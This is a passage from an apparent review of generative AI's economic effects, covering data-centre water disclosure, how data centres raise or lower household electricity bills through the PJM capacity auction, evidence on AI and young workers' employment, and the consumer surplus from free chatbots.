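Google discloses more than most operators, but for each site it reports only annual water totals, without peak-day demand, electricity use or cooling technology. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the difference in water use between Council Bluffs and Mesa comes from size and how much from cooling. The list covers only data centres that Google owns or leases in full, and it combines some of them under "other".

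Cooley and Shimabuku call for each facility to disclose its monthly water withdrawals and consumption, peak daily demand, water and energy sources, capacity and cooling technology. But many companies ask local governments and utilities to sign nondisclosure agreements, according to the German Marshall Fund. Residents may therefore have to judge a project without knowing how much water it will need on the hottest day of the year.

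## Effects on household electricity bills

Data centres share power stations and power lines with nearby homes, so they can raise or lower a household's electricity bill even if the household's own use stays the same.

### What a bill pays for

Most of an American electricity bill covers four things. Energy is the electricity itself, and its cost is mainly that of fuel and running power stations. Capacity is a payment to power stations for being available in the few hours a year when demand peaks, though some regions don't charge for it separately. Transmission is the high-voltage network, and distribution is the local lines and transformers.

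Because much of this cost is fixed, new demand can raise or lower the average price. In a hypothetical example, a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year, spends 5 cents on fuel per kWh and sells a billion kWh a year. The fixed costs add 10 cents per kWh, so the average price is 15 cents. A new data centre would then need another 250 million kWh a year.

| Case | Fixed costs per year | Sales (kWh) | Average price per kWh |
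|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $100 million | 1 billion | 15 cents |
| Data centre arrives, spare capacity | $100 million | 1.25 billion | 13 cents |
| Data centre arrives, new plant and lines needed | $150 million | 1.25 billion | 17 cents |
| New plant and lines built, data centre never arrives | $150 million | 1 billion | 20 cents |

The price falls if serving the data centre requires less than $25 million a year of new investment and rises if it requires more. In the third case, the data centre pays $42.5 million at the average price but adds $62.5 million to the utility's costs, and the other customers cover the remaining $20 million. If the utility charged the data centre the full $62.5 million, the other customers would still pay 15 cents.

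Data centres' steady, predictable demand can help limit household bills because, as the IEA notes, such demand makes better use of expensive plants and grids. But data centres are also large, clustered and quick to build, so they are likely to need new investment wherever they are located, which can raise bills.

### What happened up to 2024

Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, compared how average electricity prices changed after inflation in the 48 contiguous states between 2019 and 2024. They related each state's price change to its growth in electricity demand and seven other factors, including rooftop solar, exposure to gas prices and a separate term for California. Demand growth of 10% was associated with a price decrease of 0.6 cents per kWh (standard error 0.1 cents). In California, prices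 rose by 6.2 cents per kWh, largely because of wildfires.

The second row of the table probably explains this. Utilities were spending heavily in those years to replace old lines, which they would have done anyway, and rising sales spread that cost more widely.

This finding is limited evidence about bills today. The association was weaker and no longer statistically significant for residential prices alone. Commercial customers led the growth, and Wiser and colleagues write that the usual ways of dividing costs have tended to favour large customers. The study also measures growth in all electricity demand, not just demand from data centres. Low prices could also be partly a cause of demand growth, if developers choose states where power is cheap and likely to stay so. Wiser and colleagues argue that customers respond little to prices within five years, but this is more convincing for existing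 homes and shops than for a company choosing a site.

The main limitation is that the data stop in 2024, when many grids still had spare capacity. Wiser and colleagues cite the mid-Atlantic capacity auctions as proof that a surge in demand can raise bills quickly. In a December 2025 talk, *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, Wiser (2025) summed up the outlook as "It could go either way".

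### The PJM capacity auction

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and wholesale market for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. To buy capacity, it forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a reserve margin and draws a demand curve from the result. Power plants offer capacity at a price per megawatt per day. PJM accepts the cheapest offers until they meet the curve, and every accepted plant gets the same price, including those that have run for decades. When supply is tight, a few extra gigawatts in the forecast can therefore raise the price of every megawatt PJM buys.

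*Are AI Datacenters Increasing Electric Bills for American Households?* (Mahesh, Eliahou Ontiveros and Pandey, 2026) reports a capacity price of $29 per megawatt-day for the year to May 2025. The American Public Power Association gives $269.92 for the following year and $329.17 for the year after. The last three auctions all ended at a price cap approved by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

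In its latest capacity auction, PJM bought capacity for the year from June 2028 at $325 per megawatt-day, for a total of $16.4 billion (PJM, 2026). It still fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. Only 525 MW of the 138,318 MW it bought came from new plants or upgrades, so nearly all the money will go to existing plants. Most of the increase is therefore a transfer from customers to plant owners (a pecuniary effect), although the high price may also have kept some old plants open.

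Mahesh and colleagues estimate what a capacity price of $329 per megawatt-day costs a household. For a customer whose demand never varies, the price works out to $13.70 per MWh. They assume a home's average use is only 40% of its peak, which raises the cost to about $34 per MWh, or 3.4 cents per kWh. A typical PJM household uses 880 kWh a month and would pay about $30 a month for capacity, compared with less than $3 at the old price.

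### How much of the 2026 increase came from data centres

Wholesale power in PJM cost an average of $136.53 per MWh in the first quarter of 2026, 76% more than a year earlier. Ostrovsky, citing PJM's independent market monitor, attributes up to a quarter of the increase to data centres, whereas the headlines of Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) and E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026) attribute all of it to them.

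The lower figure fits the monitor's own data much better. In Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), the energy component was $155.39 per MWh in January, when a late-month winter storm put about 21 GW of PJM's power stations out of action, and had fallen to $40.38 by March. Capacity cost between $16 and $21 per MWh in each of those months. Even if capacity had been free the year before, it could not explain a third of a $59 increase.

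The first half of the year shows the same pattern less sharply:

| Wholesale cost per MWh | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 | $23.47 |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 | $13.22 |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 | $1.06 |
| Other | $1.73 | $2.32 | $0.59 |
| Total | $76.16 | $114.50 | $38.34 |

Monitoring Analytics estimates the effect of data centres by recalculating past auctions without their demand. It concludes that wholesale power would have cost $103.40 per MWh in the first half of 2026 instead of $114.50. The $11 difference accounts for at most 29% of the year's price increase, because data centres had already raised capacity costs in June 2025. It would add about $10 to the monthly bill of a household using 880 kWh, if the utility passed it on in full at the average rate. Homes probably pay somewhat more because their demand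 varies more than that of factories and offices. Utility Dive (2026) reports a similar effect of $10.48 per MWh, or 9% of the wholesale price, for the year through July.

These estimates cover all data centres, so AI's share is smaller. They also leave out any effect on energy and transmission costs. Data centres add to demand in the coldest and hottest hours, when PJM has to run its most expensive plants, and nobody has published a comparable estimate of what that costs. The total effect of data centres is therefore likely to be more than $11 per MWh, but how much more is unknown.

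Monitoring Analytics attributes $29.4 billion, or 46% of all capacity charges in the last four auctions, to data centres. Customers have yet to pay much of that, because the latest two auctions cover June 2027 to May 2029.

### The dispute over PJM's forecasts

Mahesh and colleagues blame PJM. They work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on data centres and power markets, and produced the article with a futures brokerage. They mainly object that the auction price depends on PJM's forecast of data-centre demand, which they consider too high because construction and chip deliveries are running late. PJM cut that forecast by 800 MW in 2024 and by 1.1 GW in 2025. It also changed how it rates the reliability of gas plants, which removed 14 GW of capacity on paper. In a later article, *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that errors in PJM's model cost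 its customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

The market monitor's calculations support part of this. Removing all data centres from the auction for 2025/26 would have cut payments by $9.33 billion, and removing only those not yet running would have cut them by $7.74 billion, so customers were paying mainly for demand that PJM expected but that did not yet exist. But PJM's corrections of about 1 GW are small compared with the 7.9 GW of data-centre demand in that auction. The change to gas plants is larger, but it could also be a fair correction, because 21 GW of plants failed in the January storm.

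The two explanations are compatible, because an overestimate of data-centre demand can raise bills only because developers are planning so many data centres. The auction turns those plans into charges before the buildings exist. The monitor, which blames data centres, supports a similar remedy. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it takes data centres out of the forecast.

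Texas has a building boom comparable to PJM's but no capacity auction. Power stations there earn money from energy sales, and prices can rise from a normal $10–50 per MWh to as much as $5,000 when supply is short. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, forecast in 2025 that data centres could need 77.9 GW by 2030, up from 29.6 GW in the previous year's forecast. The higher forecast had little direct effect on prices, and ERCOT later discounted most developers' requests by about half in its planning. Ostrovsky writes that prices in Texas rose in line with the national average, substantially less than in PJM.

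In favour of the SemiAnalysis argument, prices for future energy deliveries rose by similar amounts over a year in both markets, 11–17% in Texas and 12–20% in PJM, and the big difference was in capacity costs. But Texas differs in more than its auction rules. It is a single state outside FERC's jurisdiction, and it has added solar, wind, batteries and gas plants quickly. The comparison shows that a grid can take on many data centres without a sharp rise in prices, but not how much lower PJM's prices would have been with better forecasts and the same shortage of new plants.

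### When a planned data centre is never built

A utility has to order transformers and build lines years before a large customer uses them. If the customer then cancels, who pays depends on the contract and on what the state regulator allows. Without a deposit, an exit fee or a guaranteed minimum payment, the utility will usually ask to recover the money from its other customers, as in the last row of the invented example, where the price reaches 20 cents.

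A data centre that opens but uses less electricity than planned causes a milder version of the same problem. The IEA reports that operators often request a larger grid connection than they need at first and add servers gradually. Capacity auctions also create this risk, because customers must pay the auction price even if the forecast demand never appears. E&E News quotes the monitor as saying that the effects on PJM's customers so far are "very large and are not reversible".

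### Special tariffs and company pledges

Utilities have responded with large-load tariffs, separate contract terms for very big customers. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator ordered the utility AEP Ohio to charge new data centres for at least 85% of the power they say they need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, and to charge an exit fee to those that cancel. AEP Ohio's list of requests then shrank from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that the tariff drove away many speculative projects. That should reduce the risk of building power lines that go unused, but it does not show that households' bills are lower than they would have been without the tariff.

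Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centres. In March, several of the largest technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power and grid upgrades that their data centres need. There is little evidence on whether such measures protect households. *The effects of load growth on electricity prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University, argues that future prices will depend heavily on how well regulators and companies carry out these measures.

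A company in PJM can raise its neighbours' bills even if it keeps its promise. A tariff can make it pay for its own substation and lines, but its demand still pushes up the capacity price that everyone pays to existing plants. Preventing this would require new supply to match the new demand. Since June 2026, PJM has helped large customers find new power stations to contract with, often for ten years or more, but Fortune (2026) notes that PJM does not require such contracts. Monitoring Analytics wants a separate auction in which data centres buy their own capacity.

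PJM also planned an emergency purchase of extra capacity for autumn 2026. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase, according to Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (2026).

Data centres could also avoid adding to peak demand. PJM is developing rules that would let them connect sooner if they agree to use less electricity when the grid is short of power. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that US data centres could free up 76 GW of grid capacity by giving up 0.25% of their annual consumption at the right times. The obstacle is partly commercial, because an operator that has spent tens of thousands of dollars per kilowatt on computers loses money whenever they are idle.

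## Employment, especially among young workers

Generative AI can reduce employment by doing tasks that employers used to pay people to do, but it may also increase employment by making workers more productive and so raising demand for what they produce. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that the net effect is still uncertain. Most studies find little or no effect on total employment so far. The evidence of harm mainly concerns people in their early twenties, who are finding it harder to get jobs in the occupations where AI can do the most.

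### AI exposure scores

Few employers report when they started using AI or what they use it for, so most researchers compare occupations instead of firms. They score each occupation's AI exposure by how many of its tasks AI could do or speed up. Many studies use the scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, which they produced by having GPT-4 rate how far a language model could take over each task listed in O*NET, an American database of occupations.

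Researchers then sort occupations by exposure score into five groups (quintiles) and compare how employment in each group has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They use the less exposed groups to estimate how employment in the more exposed groups would have changed without AI, so the comparison is fair only if employment in all the groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

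A high AI exposure score means that AI could do a task, not that anyone uses it for that task. It doesn't measure whether AI would replace workers or help them, or whether lower prices would attract more customers. Every worker in an occupation gets the same score, regardless of experience. The scores cover only existing tasks, so they miss any new kinds of work that AI creates.

Measures of actual use differ from exposure scores for some occupations. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to O*NET tasks. A research review from the think tank Brookings notes that several clerical and office jobs rank high on exposure but low on current use. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, is more confident in the exposure scores, citing research in which they closely matched how people used Microsoft's Copilot. That match is uncertain because researchers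 usually rely on a language model to guess which occupation a conversation belongs to.

Chandar also argues that the exposure scores gain credibility when they predict changes in employment. But exposed occupations also employ more graduates, pay more and allow more remote work than other occupations, and any of these differences could explain why the scores predict those changes.

### The "Canaries" study

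The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. The paper uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. Its main sample includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026.

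They find no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The picture is different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were 89 in the exposed group and 110 in the less exposed group at the end:

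shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

Employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment among their less exposed peers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Almost half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed group, so 19% is not the share of jobs that disappeared. The gap can also overstate the loss if young people choose different occupations. Suppose, with invented figures, that each group starts with 100 workers and that five people who would have joined the exposed group join the other one instead. The exposed group ends with 95 workers and the other with 105, a gap of almost 10%, although total employment is unchanged. Such switching cannot be the whole explanation, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by 1.9% while employment in every older age group grew.

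On the same simple measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in the latest version of the study. This increase is smaller than the rise in the study's headline figures, from 13% to 16% and then 19%, because the first two were adjusted for changes at each firm and the third was not.

Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in less exposed ones. Base pay hardly differed between the two groups, but this excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly exposed jobs.

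The clearest sign that AI is involved is that young workers' employment growth varies with how people use it. Anthropic's index separates conversations in which the user hands a task to Claude from those in which the user works on it with Claude. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the first kind of use. This association weakens with age, and employment growth shows no such decline with collaborative use. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern.

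In the states where people use Claude most, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19%, more than in states where they use it less. This is weaker evidence because those states could also differ in other ways, such as the size of their technology industries.

### How reliable the 19% is

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. They found that young workers' employment grew more slowly in the most exposed quintile of occupations than in the least exposed, and they tested this gap by comparing occupations that are alike in other respects. The figures below give the gap in percentage points.

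| Difference between occupations that the comparison allows for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote or hybrid work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | 8.0 | 5.1 |

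Controlling for education makes by far the biggest difference. It halves the gap among firms in the data since 2018 and leaves the result only marginally significant. Among firms in the data since 2021, the remaining gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The education adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, because generative AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from courses and textbooks. But if young graduates also suffered a separate setback, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted figure is closer to the truth. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, so poorer preparation among graduates cannot explain all of it.

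The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed quintiles was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but 2.2 in the survey, where the confidence interval included zero.

In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. They conflict in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing 24.5 points faster in the most exposed occupations and ADP shows it growing 7.4 points more slowly. Changes to how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the discrepancy, and young people moving to employers outside the ADP sample may also contribute. The finding is therefore fairly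 solid for private white-collar industries, but applying the 19% to all young Americans would be a mistake.

The estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have also become less stable. In their summary of the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that these estimates still point in the same direction but depend more on how the calculation is set up.

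### Rival explanations

According to Brookings, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings fell more in occupations more exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They argue that rising interest rates fit this timing better than AI does. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before the release.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that jobs in rate-sensitive industries such as construction tend to have low AI exposure, and that adjusting for rate sensitivity barely changes their main estimate. This adjustment may miss some of the effect of rates because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, and those responses mostly reflect goods-producing industries, not office work. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening after rates peaked and started to fall.

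Frank and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. The ADP data also show an earlier decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose during the pandemic and peaked in mid-2020 at about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. It was back to about the 2018–2019 level by November 2022, and by mid-2026 it had fallen a further 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped at the old level.

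That is a good argument against a simple return to normal. But the same figures imply that exposed occupations lost between 5 and 6 points a year before ChatGPT's release and slightly less than 5 points a year after it, so on average the decline did not speed up.

AI would better explain a decline that began later. *What is really happening to jobs?*, an evidence review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls, the decline for young workers became notable only in 2024. By then the models were much more capable and many more firms used them. If AI's effect did begin around 2024, some of the 19%, which is measured from November 2022, must have other causes.

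Remote work could also have harmed young workers in exposed jobs. New recruits learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so firms that went remote may prefer experienced staff. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring shrank considerably once they controlled for remote work. In the ADP payroll data it shrank only a little, even when Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied the method as closely as they could. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts instead of payroll records. The gap between more and less exposed young workers also exists in jobs that people cannot do from home, which include exposed jobs such as bank teller and receptionist.

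Technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic and later cut back. Dropping those firms or all computer occupations from the sample changes the results very little, so over-hiring in technology is not the main cause.

A general hiring freeze is harder to rule out. American firms have recently been hiring fewer people and losing fewer, which hurts anyone who doesn't yet have a job. Occupations exposed to AI often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a freeze would affect this age group most even without AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find similar gaps in jobs that don't require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds, whom more and less exposed occupations recruit at similar rates.

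AI has probably contributed to the gap, particularly since 2024, but nobody can yet say how much. Chandar suggests an experiment in which an AI company offers discounts to randomly chosen firms and researchers track employment at all of them for months or years. Such a trial would avoid most of these disputes.

### Unemployment and employers' use of AI

American household surveys show no clear effect of AI on unemployment. SIEPR calculates that the unemployment rate has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. It cites a March 2026 study by Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic as further evidence that unemployment has not risen faster among exposed workers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Lichtenberg (2026),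 in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote in July that it did not see a significant impact on the US labour market.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, reached a similar result on 14 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that the lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment.

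The unemployment rate among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested whether AI had worsened employment in the summer of 2026, when they expected any effect to be easiest to detect. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but were not officially counted as unemployed. They found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

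These findings may be consistent with the payroll data. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and instead takes a job in a shop or stays at university lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. Household surveys also include few young people in any one occupation, so they could miss a moderate effect.

Studies of individual firms disagree about whether adopting AI reduces junior employment. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used the wording of job adverts to identify American firms that had adopted AI, and found that junior employment fell at those firms after adoption. Humlum and Vestergaard combined Danish government employment registers with surveys that asked workers whether their employers encouraged them to use AI. Chandar reports that they found no difference in entry-level hiring between firms that had adopted AI and those that had not. According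 to SIEPR, they found that AI had changed workers' tasks but not their employment, hours or earnings.

Chandar suggests that differences in the labour markets, the definitions of adoption or the statistical methods could explain the disagreement. The American firms also differed somewhat from the others before they adopted AI, which makes their result less convincing. The Danish result rests on better data, but the overall estimates that Chandar cites run only through 2024, so they don't cover the effect of the much more capable agents of 2026 on employment.

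One study in SIEPR's review found that employment at firms that bought AI tools grew by 10% over the next two years. The tools may have had little to do with this growth, because the firms may already have been doing well, with more money for software and more reason to hire.

AI may also affect pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a white paper from the asset manager Apollo, compared 321 occupations using Anthropic's data. They estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in occupations where people use AI heavily, but they detected no effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found a gap in employment with little change in base pay.

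Apollo's result needs confirmation. The estimated decline is 24.3% for service workers and not significant for top earners, even though exposed occupations tend to pay more than average. Something other than AI may have slowed pay in the lower-paid group.

### France, Sweden and Canada

The French evidence looks much like the American payroll data. In *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. They also find that fewer contracts have ended and that total employment at firms that use AI heavily does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

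Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. This does not mean that France loses 75,000 jobs a year, because hiring can also fall when employees stay longer and leave fewer vacancies. Young applicants are still worse off in that case, since there are fewer openings for them.

In the French press, Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion. It reports a 28% fall in junior hires in office occupations and presents remote workers as the first to lose their jobs to AI. But remote work overlaps with exposure to AI and could reduce junior hiring by itself, which makes the cause harder to identify.

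*Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (Örebro University, 2026) finds that employment in occupations exposed to AI has shifted from younger to older workers in Sweden. The researchers attribute the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weaker economy, so AI may have affected who gets the remaining jobs more than the number of jobs.

Evidence of an AI effect is weaker in Canada. Statistics Canada's January study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in occupations both with and without exposure to AI. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that the agency concluded in November that AI was not necessarily to blame for weak youth hiring. According to Head Topics, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little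 exposure to AI.

The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment has risen in occupations highly exposed to AI compared with less exposed ones. As in the United States, the risk has risen because people are taking longer to find jobs, not because they are losing them more often. The comparison starts in 2019, so some of the increase could predate ChatGPT.

### Effects that reach all workers

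Comparing exposed with less exposed occupations can reveal only the difference between them. If AI affects both groups equally, the effect cancels out:

measured gap = (shared effect + extra effect on exposed jobs) − shared effect = extra effect on exposed jobs

Suppose AI removes 2% of jobs everywhere and another 5% in exposed occupations. Comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones gives a loss of 5%, although exposed occupations have lost 7%. Now suppose instead that AI makes goods cheaper, people spend the savings, and employment rises by 3% everywhere before the same extra 5% loss in exposed occupations. The comparison still gives a loss of 5%, even though the economy lost jobs in the first case and may have gained them in the second, if the less exposed group is large enough.

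AI can also affect workers in less exposed jobs, which would make them a poor guide to what would have happened without it. Applicants who fail to find office work may compete for these jobs and push down wages. Building data centres creates work for electricians and construction workers, whose jobs have little exposure, and this would widen the measured gap between the two groups even if AI had eliminated no office jobs.

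National totals include all these effects, but there is no economy without AI to compare them with. They can still rule out a very large change. Brookings reports that the mix of occupations has shifted over the past three years about as fast as it did after commercial computing arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. But other changes in the economy could easily hide an effect of 1% or 2% on total employment. DG Trésor similarly concludes that studies cannot yet establish AI's total effect, because firms have adopted it only modestly and too little time has passed.

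### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

More and more companies mention AI when they announce job cuts. This is weak evidence that AI caused the cuts, because companies choose which explanation to give and have reasons to choose AI. Brookings observes that a chief executive can take more pride in attributing layoffs to AI than in admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic. Investors also regularly ask companies how they will use AI to save money, and companies can point to job cuts in response.

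Some employers' announcements attributing layoffs to AI are probably accurate. DG Trésor finds that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and information technology, two of the most exposed industries. A Californian study by Hyman and colleagues, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees. It used unemployment insurance claims, which do not depend on how employers publicly explain layoffs.

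SIEPR adds that some companies may be cutting staff to free up money for AI investments. AI would have contributed to those job losses, since the companies might have kept the staff if they had no AI to invest in, but the losses would not be evidence that AI can do the work.

Layoff announcements can also understate AI's effect. According to SIEPR, human resources executives say the effect shows up more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in dismissals. A company that decides not to replace a departing assistant, for example, makes no layoff announcement.

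Firms face less pressure to impress investors when they answer anonymous surveys. In US Census Bureau data, only 5% of firms report that AI has affected their employment, and as many report gains as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said that AI had not yet changed their headcount or productivity. Both figures come from SIEPR's review. They are consistent with AI having no large effect on total employment, but a firm may also fail to notice that it has gradually stopped hiring junior workers.

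### Job quality, retraining and lost apprenticeships

Researchers have studied the number of jobs much more than the quality of those jobs. Brookings cites a study by Jiang and colleagues (2025) that found AI exposure was associated with longer hours and lower satisfaction. A worker who kept the same job and salary but worked longer and under more pressure would be worse off, and employment figures would not show it. Other workers may benefit because AI takes over the tedious part of their work. Chandar writes that researchers do not know how workers' tasks have changed after their employers adopted AI.

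Little is known about retraining either. Chandar asks whether a receptionist and a software developer who lose their jobs should both retrain as nurses, given how different their skills are. To design a good programme, policymakers would need to know which occupations are short of workers, which of those AI is unlikely to affect soon, and who could realistically move into them. AI might make retraining easier by teaching each person individually, but Chandar says this is also unknown.

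Besides affecting the young people who miss out, the loss of junior jobs could reduce the supply of future senior staff. Junior employees traditionally do routine work while they learn from experienced colleagues. If AI does that work more cheaply, firms have less reason to employ them, and they may never acquire the judgement that senior roles require. EconoTimes reports that former Federal Reserve economist Claudia Sahm has asked where future senior leaders would come from if junior roles disappeared.

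This could be an externality and not only a transfer between employers and workers. A firm pays to train a junior accountant, who may then take those skills to another employer, so the firm captures only part of the benefit, as with the scientific research in Pigou's example. Until now, the routine work trainees do has helped cover the cost of training them. If AI removes the value of that work, each firm may sensibly hire fewer trainees and rely on other firms to produce experienced staff.

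Brynjolfsson and colleagues find in payroll data that employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. Today's juniors would need years in a job to learn those skills. If fewer of them get that experience, a resulting shortage of experienced workers might not appear until the 2030s. No study has yet measured how much training has been lost or whether firms are providing it in some other way.

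## Unpriced economic effects on users, publishers and reviewers

Official statistics track jobs and wages, even when economists dispute why they changed. They record little of generative AI's other economic effects because no money changes hands. People get free help they might otherwise have paid for, websites lose readers to AI summaries of their articles, and volunteers check contributions that took seconds to produce.

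### What free chatbots are worth to their users

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. A free chatbot has no price, so economists ask users what payment they would accept to go without it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026. Each user saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and said whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange.

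The share of users who refuse each offer traces out a demand curve. Half would accept about $11.40, which is the median valuation. The mean is the area under the curve up to $500, and comes to $124.50. The annual total follows from the mean:

consumer surplus = $124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion

The latest estimate of generative AI's value to users, in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. Individual users' valuations fell slightly between March and July, so the recent growth came from new users.

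These totals depend heavily on a minority. In the March survey, 12% refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for about $60 of the $124.50 mean. If every user valued AI at the median, the total would be about $16 billion. The $500 cap probably makes the estimate too low, but the choice was hypothetical, and people may ask for more in a survey than they would take in cash. The question also assumes that only the respondent loses access. A student might demand more to give up a chatbot if classmates kept theirs than if the whole class gave them up.

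Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that users capture most of the gains, because the surplus far exceeds their figure of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. That figure comes from a July 2025 forecast, and the comparison is very different when the median is used. The survey is good evidence that some people value these tools highly, but weaker evidence for any particular total. Users receive this benefit themselves, so it is not an externality. The estimate does not subtract lost expertise or harm to other people.

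Gross domestic product (GDP) measures the market value of what a country produces. It includes chatbot subscriptions and the construction of data centres, but almost none of the value of free use. If a family uses a free chatbot to translate a letter instead of paying a translator $60, GDP falls by $60, although the family still gets its translation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab points out that spending on repairs and clean-up can raise GDP. Some of the damage AI does could therefore count as output.

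GDP also leaves out unpaid work at home. Blank, Schubert and Zhang studied internet browsing and expect home use to make up a substantial share of generative AI's economic impact, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. They warn against drawing conclusions about how people spend their unpaid hours overall, because their data did not cover smartphones.

### Productivity gains and who receives them

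Most productivity studies measure gains where they arise, in a worker's output or a firm's accounts. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), for example, used field experiments at an online retailer to estimate how much sales rose when the company added generative AI to tasks such as answering questions before a sale. Its lower estimate, for all the uses combined, is $4.63 per customer per year, if the effects last.

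This is the retailer's gain in sales, which is not the same as the gain to society. Customers benefited if the chatbot helped them find something better, but some of the money might otherwise have gone to another shop. The calculation also leaves out any increase in returned goods.

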